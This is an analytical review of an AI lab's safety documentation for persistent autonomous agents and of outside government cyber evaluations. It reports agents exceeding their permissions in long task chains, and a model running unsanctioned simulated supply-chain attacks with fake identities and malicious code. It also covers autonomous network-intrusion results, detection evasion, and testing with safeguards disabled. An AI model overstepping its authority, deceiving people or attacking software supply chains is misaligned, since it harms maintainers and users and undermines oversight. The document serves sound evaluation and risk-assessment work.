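On September 29, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It can carry out recurring jobs, contact its user by text message, email or Slack, and hand work to other agents. After finishing a task, a dot can look for other useful things to do within a time budget.

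OpenAI documented dots in an appendix to Astra's system card and did not make a separate capability determination for them. In a capabilities section of only a few sentences, OpenAI states that dots run on Astra, which it treats as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, and refers readers to the original tests. It does not give dots a rating for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI did judge the safeguards separately. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal Safeguards Report and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch of dots. OpenAI also checked that the filters still worked in the new product, where they blocked 92 percent of ordinary accounts' attempts at exploit development and security testing, the same share as in Codex.

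Most of the new tests concerned behaviour over time. In one, OpenAI gave a dot a series of related tasks whose permissions changed along the way. The dot moderately exceeded its authority in 8.6 percent of cases with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations. In a different test, OpenAI explicitly withdrew a permission, and the dot adapted in all 17 cases. These results show that persistence can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

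They do not show whether persistence makes the agent more capable. This hardly matters for the cybersecurity tier, because Astra was already at the highest level. It matters more for biology, where persistence could help an agent with the unaided, start-to-finish work that is one route to Critical. OpenAI reported no test of this for dots. It had acknowledged in the main part of the card that "longer rollouts", which dots provide, might reveal abilities its tests had missed.

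The inherited rating is probably right, because Astra's biology scores were well below most of the Critical thresholds and an agent that cannot design a new pathogen will not necessarily succeed by trying for longer. It is also better supported than the rating for the o3 version of Operator, because OpenAI had tested Astra as an agent with many tools. But a short experiment comparing a dot with an ordinary session on the same long biological task would have provided direct evidence.

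### Outside evidence

The day before dots launched, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects. The simulations involved no real systems.

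This result appears to conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's main test of the same kind, Astra never attacked a tempting target outside its assignment, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of the hardest cases. Both results can be accurate, since the tests presented different temptations, and OpenAI had warned that its own test covered only two planted services. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, called the company's picture of a careful and trustworthy Astra "unintentionally comical". The criticism applies more to the safeguards than to the risk tier, because OpenAI regards the model's alignment as its main protection against unauthorised actions.

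AISI's finding also concerns creating identities to deceive people, a kind of attack that OpenAI's cyber tests mostly leave out. A browser makes this deception easier, and it is hard to measure by asking a model to exploit software.

The strongest outside support for the Critical rating came three months after the launch. AISI had been building simulated company networks of increasing difficulty. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation that requires a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

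On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. AISI had developed its newer ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. For Zero Energy, its designers considered likely threats, reviewed the network's security and deliberately left no route into it, so a model could succeed only by finding a path they had not intended.

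| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed attempts; an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor | Succeeded in all 12 attempts |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the interrupted attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

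The result is relevant to the other route to Critical, which is carrying out a novel attack from start to finish. OpenAI had less evidence for this route in September because its supervised exercises involved individual pieces of software. Zero Energy required an attack on a whole network, and nobody had planted the solution. AISI said the results were evidence of a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

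The conditions still favoured the attacker. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company might detect an attack that lasts five hours, and Astra had succeeded in only about half of Irregular's exercises in evading detection. The model was reliable on this network, succeeding in all twelve attempts, but that result may not hold on a different network with defenders.

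*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Testing without safeguards is the right way to check a capability tier, but the result doesn't measure what an ordinary customer could do with either model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.
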